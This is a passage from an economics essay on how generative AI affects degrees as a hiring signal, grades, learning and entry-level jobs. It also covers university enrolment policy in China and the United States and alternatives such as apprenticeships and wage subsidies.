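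The decline need not last. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* models skilled workers as quicker to learn new technologies, which over time become standardised and open to everyone. Graduates could gain if AI speeds up the creation of new tools and methods, because they would master them first, but their lead will shorten if AI mainly makes existing ones easier to use.

### Cheaper coursework in the signalling model

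In Spence's model, a degree separates able people from less able ones if it lasts between D/cL and D/cH years, where D is the pay gap and cL and cH are the yearly costs of study for less able and able people. If D is 1, cL is 1 and cH is 0.5, the range is 1 to 2 years.

If AI writes weaker students' essays, studying takes them less effort, and the signal weakens just as it does when a government opens easier courses. If cL falls to 0.6, a degree again has to last at least 1.67 years to deter weaker students. At cL = 0.5, only a degree of exactly 2 years separates able students from weaker ones. Below 0.5 no length does, because any degree worth getting for an able student is also worth getting for a weaker one.

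AI may also shrink the pay gap by doing some of the work that employers paid graduates to do. If D halves and the costs of study stay the same, the range becomes 0.5 to 1. A shorter course is then enough to deter weaker students, because they have less to gain, and able people no longer find it worth studying for more than a year.

| What AI changes | cL | cH | D | Lengths that separate (years) | What an able person keeps |
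|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1.50 |
| Weaker students' costs fall | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.67 to 2 | 1.17 |
| Weaker students' costs fall further | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 only | 1.00 |
| Everyone's costs fall by 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.67 to 3.33 | 1.50 |
| The pay gap halves | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.25 |
| Weaker students' costs fall and the pay gap halves | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 to 1 | 1.08 |

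The last column is an able person's pay minus the cost of the shortest degree that works, assuming people without a degree earn 1.

Easier coursework lengthens the shortest degree that still works as a signal, and a smaller graduate pay gap shortens it. The net effect is a longer degree if the effort required of weaker students falls by a larger proportion than the pay gap. The American pay gap, measured in logarithms, fell by about 8% between 2022 and 2026, so a fall of just over 8% in that effort would be enough. This is only a rough guide, because part of the pay gap reflects skill.

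The fourth row shows that reducing the cost of study does no harm to able people if the cost falls by the same proportion for both groups. Able people study for longer, but each year costs them less. The effect on them therefore depends on the ratio between the two groups' costs, and economists disagree about how AI will change it. Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode with the economist Bo Cowgill, argues that AI can make signals less informative under some conditions, but can reveal skill more clearly when able people get more out of it. But fees and lost pay are about the same for both groups, so most of the difference in their costs comes from effort, which AI reduces.

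Universities are unlikely to lengthen their courses because of AI, but students can send a stronger signal in other ways, such as higher marks or a master's degree. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model students who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. When weaker students buy it, stronger ones must reach a higher standard to stand out. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able students buy nothing and work harder than before. Essays have no value once marked, so in this setting no student gains from AI, and all lose except perhaps a few of the weakest. As the price of AI approaches zero, students' effort does too, and everyone ends up with the pay of the least able.

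### Coursework, grades and learning

Students can pass off AI's work as their own. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite an experiment in which Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written exam answers at a British university. Examiners missed 94% of them, and the AI answers scored about half a grade boundary above real students' answers. They also cite a survey of 95,513 students at twenty American universities, which estimated that about one in ten AI users, and 26% of daily users, had handed in AI-generated work knowing that it might not be allowed.

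The effect on grades is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) followed 319 courses at a large public university in Texas from 2018 to 2025, with about 507,000 enrolments. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades in courses with more writing and coding rose by 13 percentage points, or about 30%, and average grades rose by 0.12 on a four-point scale. The increase was larger where homework counted for more of the grade, which would not happen if students had just learned more. Courses with more oral presentations, which AI cannot give for a student, showed no such rise.

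Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found no robust effect of generative AI on grades at a public university in the American Midwest. They used syllabuses to measure how much of each course's final grade came from unsupervised work, and compared courses before and after ChatGPT's release. The result depended on whether they assumed that the pandemic's effect on grades had worn off, but under either assumption they could rule out an average grade rise of more than 0.11. In courses where more of the grade came from unsupervised work, students' earlier test scores predicted their grades as accurately after ChatGPT's release as before.

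The two results are closer than they look. Chirikov's 0.12 is the difference between a course made up entirely of writing and coding and one that has none, so grades in a typical course rose by less. The Midwestern archive also lacked syllabuses from business, computer science and nursing, while business, engineering, mathematics and computing made up about half of the Texas courses. AI may well have raised grades most in subjects that the Midwestern study mostly missed. A third study, by Hausman and colleagues, found a rise of 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 at an Israeli university, but Zumel Dumlao and colleagues point out that the rise was not statistically significant in the strictest versions of the analysis.

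For the signalling model, the most important question is whether weaker students can now get the degree more easily. The Israeli study found that fewer students failed, but neither American study did. In Texas, the change was in the top grades, which makes it harder to tell good students from the best. Grades were already becoming less useful for this before AI. The share of A grades at Harvard rose from 24% in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025.

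Grades may hold up while students learn less, although access to AI improved learning in one experiment. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Everyone then took a test without AI. The students who had been allowed to use AI for the reading and essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later.

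The results depended on how students used AI. Those who asked it to explain things kept their advantage. Those who had it write for them submitted better essays at first, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than anyone else's. This last group was only 9% of AI users, or perhaps seven people. The experiment also gave students a fixed amount of time, whereas a student at home could use AI to finish an essay in ten minutes and stop there.

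Other experiments found harm. In one by Bastani and colleagues, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it and worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar tool did substantially worse on a later test. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which senior patent lawyers who had worked with an AI drafting tool later did better without it, while junior ones did not. These results would make sense if AI helps people who are trying to learn and lets others skip the work. A university that marks only the finished essay gives students little reason to learn from writing it.

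### What employers believe

Job applications show how quickly a written signal can lose its value. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they responded to the advert.

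On one freelancing site before ChatGPT, a proposal that was better tailored by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when typical bids were about $150. Freelancers who spent longer on a proposal wrote better ones and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After March 2024, the same improvement in tailoring was worth only about $15, and it no longer predicted how well the job would go. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. The value of a better reputation, which comes mostly from past jobs, rose from $28 to $46.

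Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since employers in the real market still paid something for a tailored proposal. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site and found that the site's writing tool helped weaker writers most. According to Cetemen and Ozdenoren, they also estimated that the link between a letter's quality and a reply from the employer fell by half, while employers gave more weight to work histories. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters without getting them more interviews, and that recruiters who learned that applicants had used AI gave more credit to good letters written by people.

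The same collapse is unlikely for degrees, which take years and still include exams, whereas the average freelancer spent about a minute and a half reading an advert and writing the proposal. But employers do seem to be giving less weight to marks. In a survey by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, described in Washington Monthly, nearly 1,500 executives and hiring managers chose between invented profiles of recent graduates. Candidates with internships or other industry experience came first, and one with perfect grades, honours and no work experience came last. Strada has funded the magazine, and choosing between profiles is not the same as hiring. The survey also compared graduates only with each other, so it cannot show whether employers trust the degree itself less.

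### When the first job disappears

A first job also trains new graduates and lets employers find out how good they are. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite David Deming's finding that the American college premium grows from 27% at age 25 to 60% at age 55, largely because graduates move into professional jobs where pay rises faster with time in the job. Part of a degree's value is therefore access to those jobs, and a graduate who never gets one may miss much of the premium, however good the degree.

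Suppose a firm pays a new analyst 40,000 a year, and her routine reports are worth 35,000 to it while she learns. Training her costs the firm 5,000, leaving aside her colleagues' time. If an AI system can produce the same reports for 3,000, her reports are worth only 3,000 to the firm, and the cost of training her rises to 37,000. The firm can recover that cost only if she stays. It may prefer to hire someone another firm has trained, and then it will ask for experience, not just a degree.

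Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, describe this process in South Korean software engineering. In March 2026 they interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started work. They call the pattern "absorption". Senior engineers now use AI for small bug fixes and routine programming that they would once have given to a beginner. Students use AI in their courses because everyone around them does, so they miss the struggle with difficult problems that taught earlier engineers. Yu and Moon argue that seniors and juniors see the situation so differently that neither group can correct it alone.

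A sample of fourteen people from the researchers' own networks cannot show how common this is, but the Korean job market fits the description. Yu and Moon report that job adverts in information technology fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4% were for beginners. Large companies had long recruited new engineers in yearly groups, but the leading technology firms have largely stopped doing so. The Bank of Korea's explanation is that pay is hard to change for existing staff, so the adjustment to AI falls on new entrants.

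American employers have shifted towards experience too. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed, which carried 7.5% fewer entry-level adverts in May 2026 than a year earlier and 14.7% more senior ones. People with more than ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs, so new graduates often competed with applicants who had already done the work.

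Other surveys are more encouraging. Employers planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026 than from the class of 2025. In Strada's survey, 46% of employers using AI said it had increased their entry-level hiring over the past year, and 13% said it had reduced it. But 42% of executives also said AI had given junior staff more analytical work, and 41% said it had removed routine tasks. So employers may well be hiring juniors, but for jobs that require experience. The work itself has become harder, so this isn't credential inflation as defined earlier.

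Catrinescu's model suggests why firms might let the training lapse. In it, junior staff become senior only by practising on work that AI does not do, and AI keeps taking over more of that work. A firm that stops training juniors loses no output at first, because it still has its existing seniors, so a manager who plans three years ahead would have little reason to worry. In the main version of the model, the loss begins in 2032 and reaches 9% of the firm's work by 2050. The dates rest on assumptions about how fast AI will absorb expert knowledge, which Catrinescu calls the least certain part of the model.

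Experienced people also need practice. Catrinescu cites a study of four Polish clinics that introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so other changes may have contributed.

### Checking the person, not the essay

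Universities can protect the signal by examining students under supervision. If they do this for half of each course in the model, weaker students save effort only on the other half. Their yearly cost then falls to 0.8 instead of 0.6, and a degree needs to last 1.25 years instead of 1.67 to separate the groups. Some supervised exams are already returning. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, moved its exams back to test centres where possible in March 2026 because it was worried about the security of remote ones. Teachers at the Midwestern university have also been returning to in-class exams, although they still set more unsupervised work than before the pandemic. The return to in-class exams may be one reason grades there have kept their meaning.

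A supervised three-hour exam cannot test whether a student can research a subject for a month or build a working program, though those tasks are closer to what graduates do at work. Technical methods of detecting AI use are also weak. The European Union requires AI companies to mark their output so that software can recognise it, but Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a proof that a determined user can remove even a strong watermark without spoiling the text.

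Employers can test people themselves, for example with a supervised work trial. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants who can offer both a written application, which AI can help with, and a trial done without AI. Enough trial time lets able applicants prove themselves. But Vaccari also finds that more checking can leave employers knowing less. The company selling the AI tool may respond by changing its product and prices to attract weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, and the two groups then hand in the same work. This result assumes a single AI seller, and competition between sellers offering the same tool restores the lost information. The more practical obstacle is cost, because an employer with sixty applicants cannot give them all a trial and still needs some way to choose whom to test.

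A university's name may remain a useful signal to employers even if AI makes marks less reliable. A selective university has already chosen its students, and if it chose them by a supervised entrance exam, as in China, AI-written coursework cannot weaken that choice. Employers who trust marks less could therefore rely more on the name. Galdin and Silbert found that freelancers' reputations gained value as their proposals lost value, which points in this direction, but freelancers earn their reputations by finishing jobs, which is closer to work experience than to a famous degree. The signal is also more vulnerable at American universities that choose students partly on application essays, since AI can write those too. And if employers value only the admission decision, the years of study add nothing to the signal.

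## Whether more enrolment could absorb an AI shock

If AI permanently reduced the work that employers give to beginners, waiting at university would lose much of its purpose. The 22-year-old graduate in the earlier example would find the job market as bad after his two-year master's as it is now, so studying would not spare him a bad start. The master's would cost him 100,000 in lost pay and tuition, and only the extra pay from the degree itself could make up for that.

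### The student's sums when the shock lasts

The table shows how much the master's has to raise his pay in four job markets. In the half-recovered market, a new graduate earns 5% less than normal in the first year and catches up within five years. In the worst market, the gap starts at 20% and takes ten years to close. The last column discounts future pay at 3% a year, as before.

| Job market when he finishes | Loss from a bad start after the master's | Net cost of the master's | Raise needed | Raise needed, with discounting |
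|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 0 | 78,000 | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Half recovered | 6,000 | 84,000 | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| As bad as now | 22,000 | 100,000 | 6.3% | 11.1% |
| Twice as bad | 44,000 | 122,000 | 7.8% | 13.5% |

The choice of course matters more here than the job market. Master's graduates in Ohio gained 12% on average, which would be enough to recover the cost in every row but the last. But they studied before generative AI, and even then a typical student in some fields would not have recovered the cost.

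Joblessness makes a bigger difference. In a short slump, a graduate who expected to be out of work for half of the two years a master's takes needed a raise of 2.6% to make the degree worthwhile. In a lasting shock, he faces the same year out of work after the master's and needs a raise of about 6.5%. Unemployed people have the strongest reason to study during an ordinary recession, but they lose most of that reason if the jobs are not coming back.

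If the market is getting worse, a graduate may do better to take a poor job now, while more employers are still hiring. Levy Yeyati and colleagues find that early experience has become more valuable in occupations exposed to AI, which supports this. The argument doesn't apply to a master's that takes him into a different occupation, such as nursing, because he would be leaving the weak market instead of waiting for it to improve.

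### The government's sums

In the earlier example of a country that added 200,000 university places a year, the government can close the extra places in year 5 if jobs have returned and employers can hire 1,200,000 people a year for the next four years. China's employers did something like this in the boom after 2003.

Suppose instead that AI leads firms to create new kinds of graduate job, but that these take ten years to appear in large enough numbers. If the government keeps raising the intake to keep the number of people entering work at 800,000 a year, there will be 2,000,000 extra people at university by the end of year 10. That could be a good investment if the new jobs need what these students are learning, but most of the students will have chosen a subject before anyone knew what the jobs would be.

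The method fails soonest if junior work keeps disappearing. If the number of openings falls by another 50,000 each year, the extra intake must reach 900,000 in year 8. In year 9 the government would need 1,200,000 extra places for 1,000,000 school-leavers. Longer courses would delay that point by a few years.

The American evidence does not yet show whether to expect a slow shift in employment or a continuing loss of jobs. The share of 22- to 25-year-olds with a job has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, while young workers have fallen further behind in jobs exposed to AI. Either case would produce this pattern in its early years.

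### China since 2020

China again expanded university enrolment to absorb a shock in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy a few months before students graduated. Universities admitted about 1.11 million postgraduates that year, up from 0.92 million in 2019. The increase was nearly four times the 50,000 master's places the government had added in 2009. The education ministry also revived the second bachelor's degree, a two-year course for existing graduates, which it had been phasing out.

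As in 2009, the growth outlasted the emergency, and the postgraduate intake reached about 1.30 million in 2023. The extra 380,000 students a year study for an average of two and a half years, which keeps a little under a million people out of the job market, though some of that growth would have happened anyway. The government has since turned to expanding bachelor's degrees, but on a small scale. Leading universities added 16,000 undergraduate places in 2024 and planned another 20,000 for 2025.

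*China braces for record 12.7 million graduates entering tight job market* (Zuo, 2025) reported that the number of graduates would rise from 12.22 million in 2025 to 12.7 million in 2026, and would probably keep rising for another ten years. The official estimate for 2027 is 12.99 million (Xinhua, *China expects to have 12.99 mln college graduates in 2027*, 2026). These totals include people finishing master's degrees, so part of today's pressure on the job market is pressure the government postponed a few years ago.

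Registrations for the national postgraduate entrance exam peaked at 4.74 million for 2023 entry and then fell three years in a row, according to a study cited by 环球网 (2026) from New Oriental, a company that sells exam courses. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Colleges and universities should actively change the logic of talent training*, argue that young people still want to study but no longer expect a degree to make them competitive. The fall may be over, as the Ministry of Education counted 3.43 million registrations for 2026 entry and, according to 吴 (2026) in *中国教育部：2027年全国硕士研究生报考人数为347万*, 3.47 million for 2027.

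The fall in applicants does not reduce the number of master's students, because there are still about three registrations for every place. It mostly reduces the number of people who try and fail. Many who fail spend another year preparing, which keeps them out of work without anyone teaching them, so the fall may help the job market.

School-leavers are hesitating too. AsiaOne's *Fewer Chinese teenagers register for tough university entry exam* (2026) reports that 12.9 million people registered for the university entrance exam in 2026, 450,000 fewer than the year before. The fall is partly due to a shrinking age group. Ma's *China's gaokao exam gets less competitive* (2026) also links it to a shortage of graduate jobs.

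The government now puts much of its effort into getting employers to hire. *As millions graduate, China urges SOEs, internet firms to offer more jobs* (Nurmamat, 2026) describes a campaign by eight departments that requires state-owned firms to hire more 2026 graduates, as well as people who graduated in the previous two years and are still unemployed. In June the labour ministry ran a month of online recruitment with more than 5,000 internet companies, which offered over 200,000 vacancies (Zhang, 2026, *China moves to bolster youth employment for the AI era*), or about one for every 60 graduates. Some of those jobs would have existed without the campaign.

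The education ministry is also changing what students learn. In April it added 38 undergraduate majors, including agricultural robotics and brain-computer science. Since 2025 it has been setting up 1,000 vocational courses and 1,000 "micro-majors", which are short sets of courses taken alongside a main subject. Zhang reports that over a million students have benefited. Micro-majors are cheap and do not lengthen a degree, so they do not delay entry into work. The use of the reservoir image has also changed. In March 2026 a *People's Daily* commentary applied it to new forms of employment, such as work found through online platforms.

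### The United States in 2026

American enrolment has not surged as it did after 2008. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) puts total enrolment in autumn 2026 just 0.2% above the previous year, with growth only at community colleges. This is unsurprising, since overall unemployment is low and mainly first-time job seekers are having trouble finding work.

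Master's programmes, where graduates would normally wait out a weak job market, are shrinking. The Clearinghouse's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports a 1.3% fall in master's enrolment in the spring, and The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) describes a sharp drop in the autumn. The EDU Ledger article mentions cost, new limits on federal loans and uncertainty about AI in technology fields.

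Much of the decline was among foreign students. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) found that the number of new full-time master's students in science, engineering and health fell by 10.0% in 2025, mainly among people on temporary visas. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) reports that applications from abroad fell again for 2026. Most of these students would not otherwise have been looking for work in the United States, so the drop in their numbers is weak evidence of whether Americans are using master's degrees to wait out a weak job market.

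The loan limits do make waiting harder for Americans. Under the rules summarised in the U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Student Loan Provisions* (2026), new graduate students can borrow at most $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total from 1 July 2026. New borrowers can no longer get Grad PLUS loans, which had covered the full cost of a course. Someone who borrows the maximum and pays $10,000 a year in tuition has $10,500 of the loan left to live on. People who had already borrowed for their course keep the old limits for up to three years.

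Students on professional courses can borrow up to $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. ACE's *Education Department's Final Rule on Financial Aid* (2026) lists only 11 qualifying fields, including law, medicine and theology. Borrowers will also lose the right to pause repayments during unemployment on loans made from July 2027, although a new repayment plan tied to income has a minimum payment of only $10 a month. The borrowing limits will probably keep some people out of expensive courses that would not have paid for themselves. They would also leave private lenders or families to fund a larger share of any future rush into graduate school.

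Law schools are the exception to the decline. LSAC (2026), the body that runs the entrance test, administered 196,177 tests in 2025–26, well above the 171,500 of the last boom. More than 82,000 people applied, up 8% on the year before, when the number of applicants had already risen 18.3% (McEntee, 2025, *#trending*). By 10 November 2026, LSAC had counted 10.0% more applicants for 2027 than at the same date a year earlier. If the rest apply at last year's pace, the total will reach about 89,000, just above the 2010 figure. But some people may just be applying earlier.

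Law schools admitted 65% of applicants in 2025, the lowest share since 2006, according to AccessLex Institute (2026), though first-year intake still rose by 7.9% to 42,817 that autumn (NY Daily Record, 2025). Limiting admissions should help graduates if lawyers' jobs become scarce again. Students who started in 2026 will look for work in 2029, when AI may be doing much of the research and drafting that firms give to new lawyers. In LSAC's survey of students who started in 2024, 31% expected to leave law school owing $150,000 or more.

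### How much room is left

China cannot repeat the university expansion it began in 1999, because far more of its young people already enrol. Its gross enrolment rate, which compares students of all ages with the population of normal student age, was 9.8% in 1998. It had reached 60.8% in 2024 and 61.3% in 2025, according to the education ministry's annual bulletins (*2024 年全国教育事业发展统计公报*, 2025; *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报*, 2026). Even if every young person enrolled, the number of students could grow by only about 60%. Delaying young people's entry into work any further would mainly require longer study, which costs each student more in lost pay and usually adds less to earnings than a first degree.

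The number of young people will also shrink. ShanghaiTech's *AI 变革背景下的中国教育现代化* (2026) projects that China's student-age population will peak at about 91 million in 2032 and fall to about 61 million by 2040. It is a seminar summary that its publishers compiled with help from AI, so its figures need checking, but the 2040 figure looks right. China recorded about 62 million births from 2018 to 2022, and those children will be aged 18 to 22 in 2040.

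A government that builds universities for the peak in the number of young people will have empty lecture halls and surplus lecturers when that number falls a few years later. The fall will also reduce the number of young people looking for work by about a third without any policy. This is a reason to prefer temporary measures, such as extra places in rented buildings, to new campuses. The fall would not help if junior jobs disappeared faster than the number of young people declined.

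Money for expansion is tighter than it was in 1999. ShanghaiTech describes how local governments paid for new campuses with income from land sales, and how that income has collapsed with the property market. Families could pay more, as they did after 1999, but a degree is now a less certain investment. An AI shock might strain public budgets less than a recession, because the economy could keep growing while new workers struggled. However, if more income went to profits and less to wages, governments that rely on taxing wages would not automatically collect their share.

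Teaching is harder to expand than admissions. The number of students per teacher in China nearly doubled after 1999, and postgraduates also need supervisors. Liu and Zhang think some master's programmes already fail to deliver what they promise. In a lasting shock, a degree has to justify its cost through what it adds, so growth that lowers the quality of teaching defeats the purpose.

### The political risk

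Governments also expand universities to keep the peace, and some scholars think this can backfire. Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, argues that societies become unstable when they produce far more people who expect elite positions than they can place, which he calls "elite overproduction". Those who miss out have the education and contacts to organise against those who got the positions. Turchin sees America's surplus of law graduates as an example. In 2010 he warned in *Nature* of growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the following decade.

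Filipe Campante and Davin Chor found a similar pattern in the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. Arab countries had rapidly expanded schooling but had few good jobs for educated young people. In international surveys, people who earned less than expected for their education were more likely to take part in protests. Part of Campante and Chor's explanation is that people whose skills earn little at work give up little by spending time on politics, much as unemployed people give up little by studying.

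The evidence that a surplus of graduates causes unrest is weaker than it first appears. People who care about politics may choose lower-paid work, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish this from disappointment over work making people political. Mohamed Bouazizi, the street seller whose death set off the Tunisian uprising, was widely described as an unemployed graduate but had not finished secondary school. Canada has one of the world's largest shares of graduates and little unrest. Turchin's theory also requires falling living standards and a weak state, so a surplus of graduates alone does not predict a crisis. The American unrest of 2020 fitted his forecast, but a pandemic and a police killing were more immediate causes.

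The right comparison for enrolment policy is with the same young people out of work at 18. They might be angry too, but they would have less reason to feel that someone had broken a promise. Universities also bring young people together, which made students so important in the protests that helped to end Suharto's rule. China's low-paid graduate "ants" mostly kept hoping for better careers. That hope was reasonable in a growing economy, but it might not be after a lasting loss of junior work, and the government would have had four more years to raise graduates' expectations.

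### What else the money could buy

A firm that stops hiring beginners because AI does their work needs a new reason to train anyone. Five alternatives to enrolment are meant either to give firms that reason or to take over their role in training. The evidence on them predates generative AI, and the programmes served different people, so the results in the table do not show which works best.

| Alternative | Example | Cost | Result |
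|---|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidy | Sweden's cut in payroll tax for young workers, from 2007 | By one estimate, over four times as much per extra job as hiring someone directly | Youth employment up by 2–3 points in a later study |
| Apprenticeship | Switzerland | Most employers recover it from the apprentice's work | Easier start, with an advantage over general education that shrinks with age |
| Public hiring | Britain's Future Jobs Fund, 2009–2011 | Up to £6,500 for a six-month job | Participants 11 points more likely to have an unsubsidised job two years later |
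| Short retraining | American courses designed around particular industries | Usually a few thousand dollars | Pay up by 12–34% |
| Course with paid work | Year Up, a one-year American programme | About $28,000, with employers paying more than half | Pay up by about $7,000–8,000 a year |

Sweden's subsidy was expensive because it also covered young people who already had jobs. Johan Egebark and Niklas Kaunitz, who made the cost estimate, found only a small effect on employment, but Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim later found a larger one. Paying only for new hires would waste less, but the size of the subsidy matters more in an AI shock. In the earlier example, a new analyst cost her firm 5,000 a year in training before AI and 37,000 after it. A subsidy of 10,000 would have been more than enough to get her hired before AI, but would make no difference after it.

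Apprenticeships face the same problem. Swiss firms can afford to train apprentices because they accept low pay and do useful routine work, but AI may now do some of that work more cheaply. This affects bank clerks more than electricians. Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared workers across countries and found that people with vocational training were more likely than those with general education to have jobs when young, but less likely later in life, perhaps because general education makes it easier to adapt. If AI keeps changing the work, people with vocational training could face that disadvantage earlier.

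Public hiring doesn't depend on whether a beginner is profitable. Britain's labour ministry compared participants in the Future Jobs Fund with similar young people who had not taken part, and estimated that the programme's benefits to society exceeded its cost. Participants could move on to ordinary jobs as the economy recovered, but people leaving a similar scheme during a lasting shock might not have jobs to move on to.

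Permanent public jobs avoid that difficulty but are few. China's central government is recruiting 35,700 civil servants for 2027, about 2,400 fewer than the year before, according to *China’s ‘strictest-ever’ 2027 civil service exam draws 3.45 million* (Sun, 2026). It has set aside 24,600 of the posts for new graduates, roughly one for every 530 people in the class of 2027. About 97 qualified candidates are competing for each post. The number of qualified candidates fell for the first time in seven years, but 财新网's *国考报名过审人数7年首降 “考公热”要降温了吗？* (2026) reports that stricter checks rejected 485,000 applicants. Candidates who spend months preparing and fail have put off looking for work without gaining a job or a degree.

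Short retraining has some of the best evidence behind it, because researchers assigned places at random. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of American courses that prepared low-paid workers for jobs in industries such as health care and information technology. The courses screened applicants carefully and worked with employers, so the results may not hold for everyone. Not every training programme can copy this approach. China aims to subsidise more than 10 million training places in 2026, too many to tailor to local employers' vacancies. A graduate loses far less pay on a course of a few months than on a master's. In the example, six months would cost about 18,000 before fees.

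Courses with paid work come closest to supplying what enrolment leaves out, because students return to the job market with experience as well as a certificate. Year Up gives young adults, most of them without a degree, six months of classes and then a six-month internship. A randomised trial found gains that lasted several years. The employers in Strada's survey also preferred graduates with internships to those with perfect grades. But finding enough placements is difficult. Year Up trained many of its students for computer support and back-office work in finance, which AI can increasingly do, and firms paid for the interns partly because their work was useful. If that work loses its value, governments will have to pay the employers' share or place students in hospitals, schools and workshops where there is still work for beginners.
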